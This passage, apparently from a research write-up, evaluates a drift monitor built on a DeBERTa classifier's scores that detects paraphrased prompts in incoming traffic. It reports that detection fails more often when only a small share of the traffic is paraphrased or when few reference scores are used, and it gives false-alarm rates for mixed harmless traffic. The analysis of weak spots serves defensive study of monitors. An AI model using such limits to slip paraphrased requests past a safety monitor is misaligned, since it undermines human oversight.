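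The monitor is also less sensitive when only some of the traffic changes. The expected gap between the two score distributions is proportional to the share of new prompts in the window, just as total variation is proportional to the share of corrupted documents, so at a share of 0.3 the expected gap can't exceed 0.3. At this share, the monitor for DeBERTa detected paraphrases in 4 of 10 streams with a threshold of 0.292, based on 100 reference scores. With 500 reference scores, the threshold fell to 0.187 and the monitor detected them in all 10.

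Ordinary variety in harmless traffic can also cause false alarms. When Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code and creative writing, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the threshold on a sample of the mixed traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.
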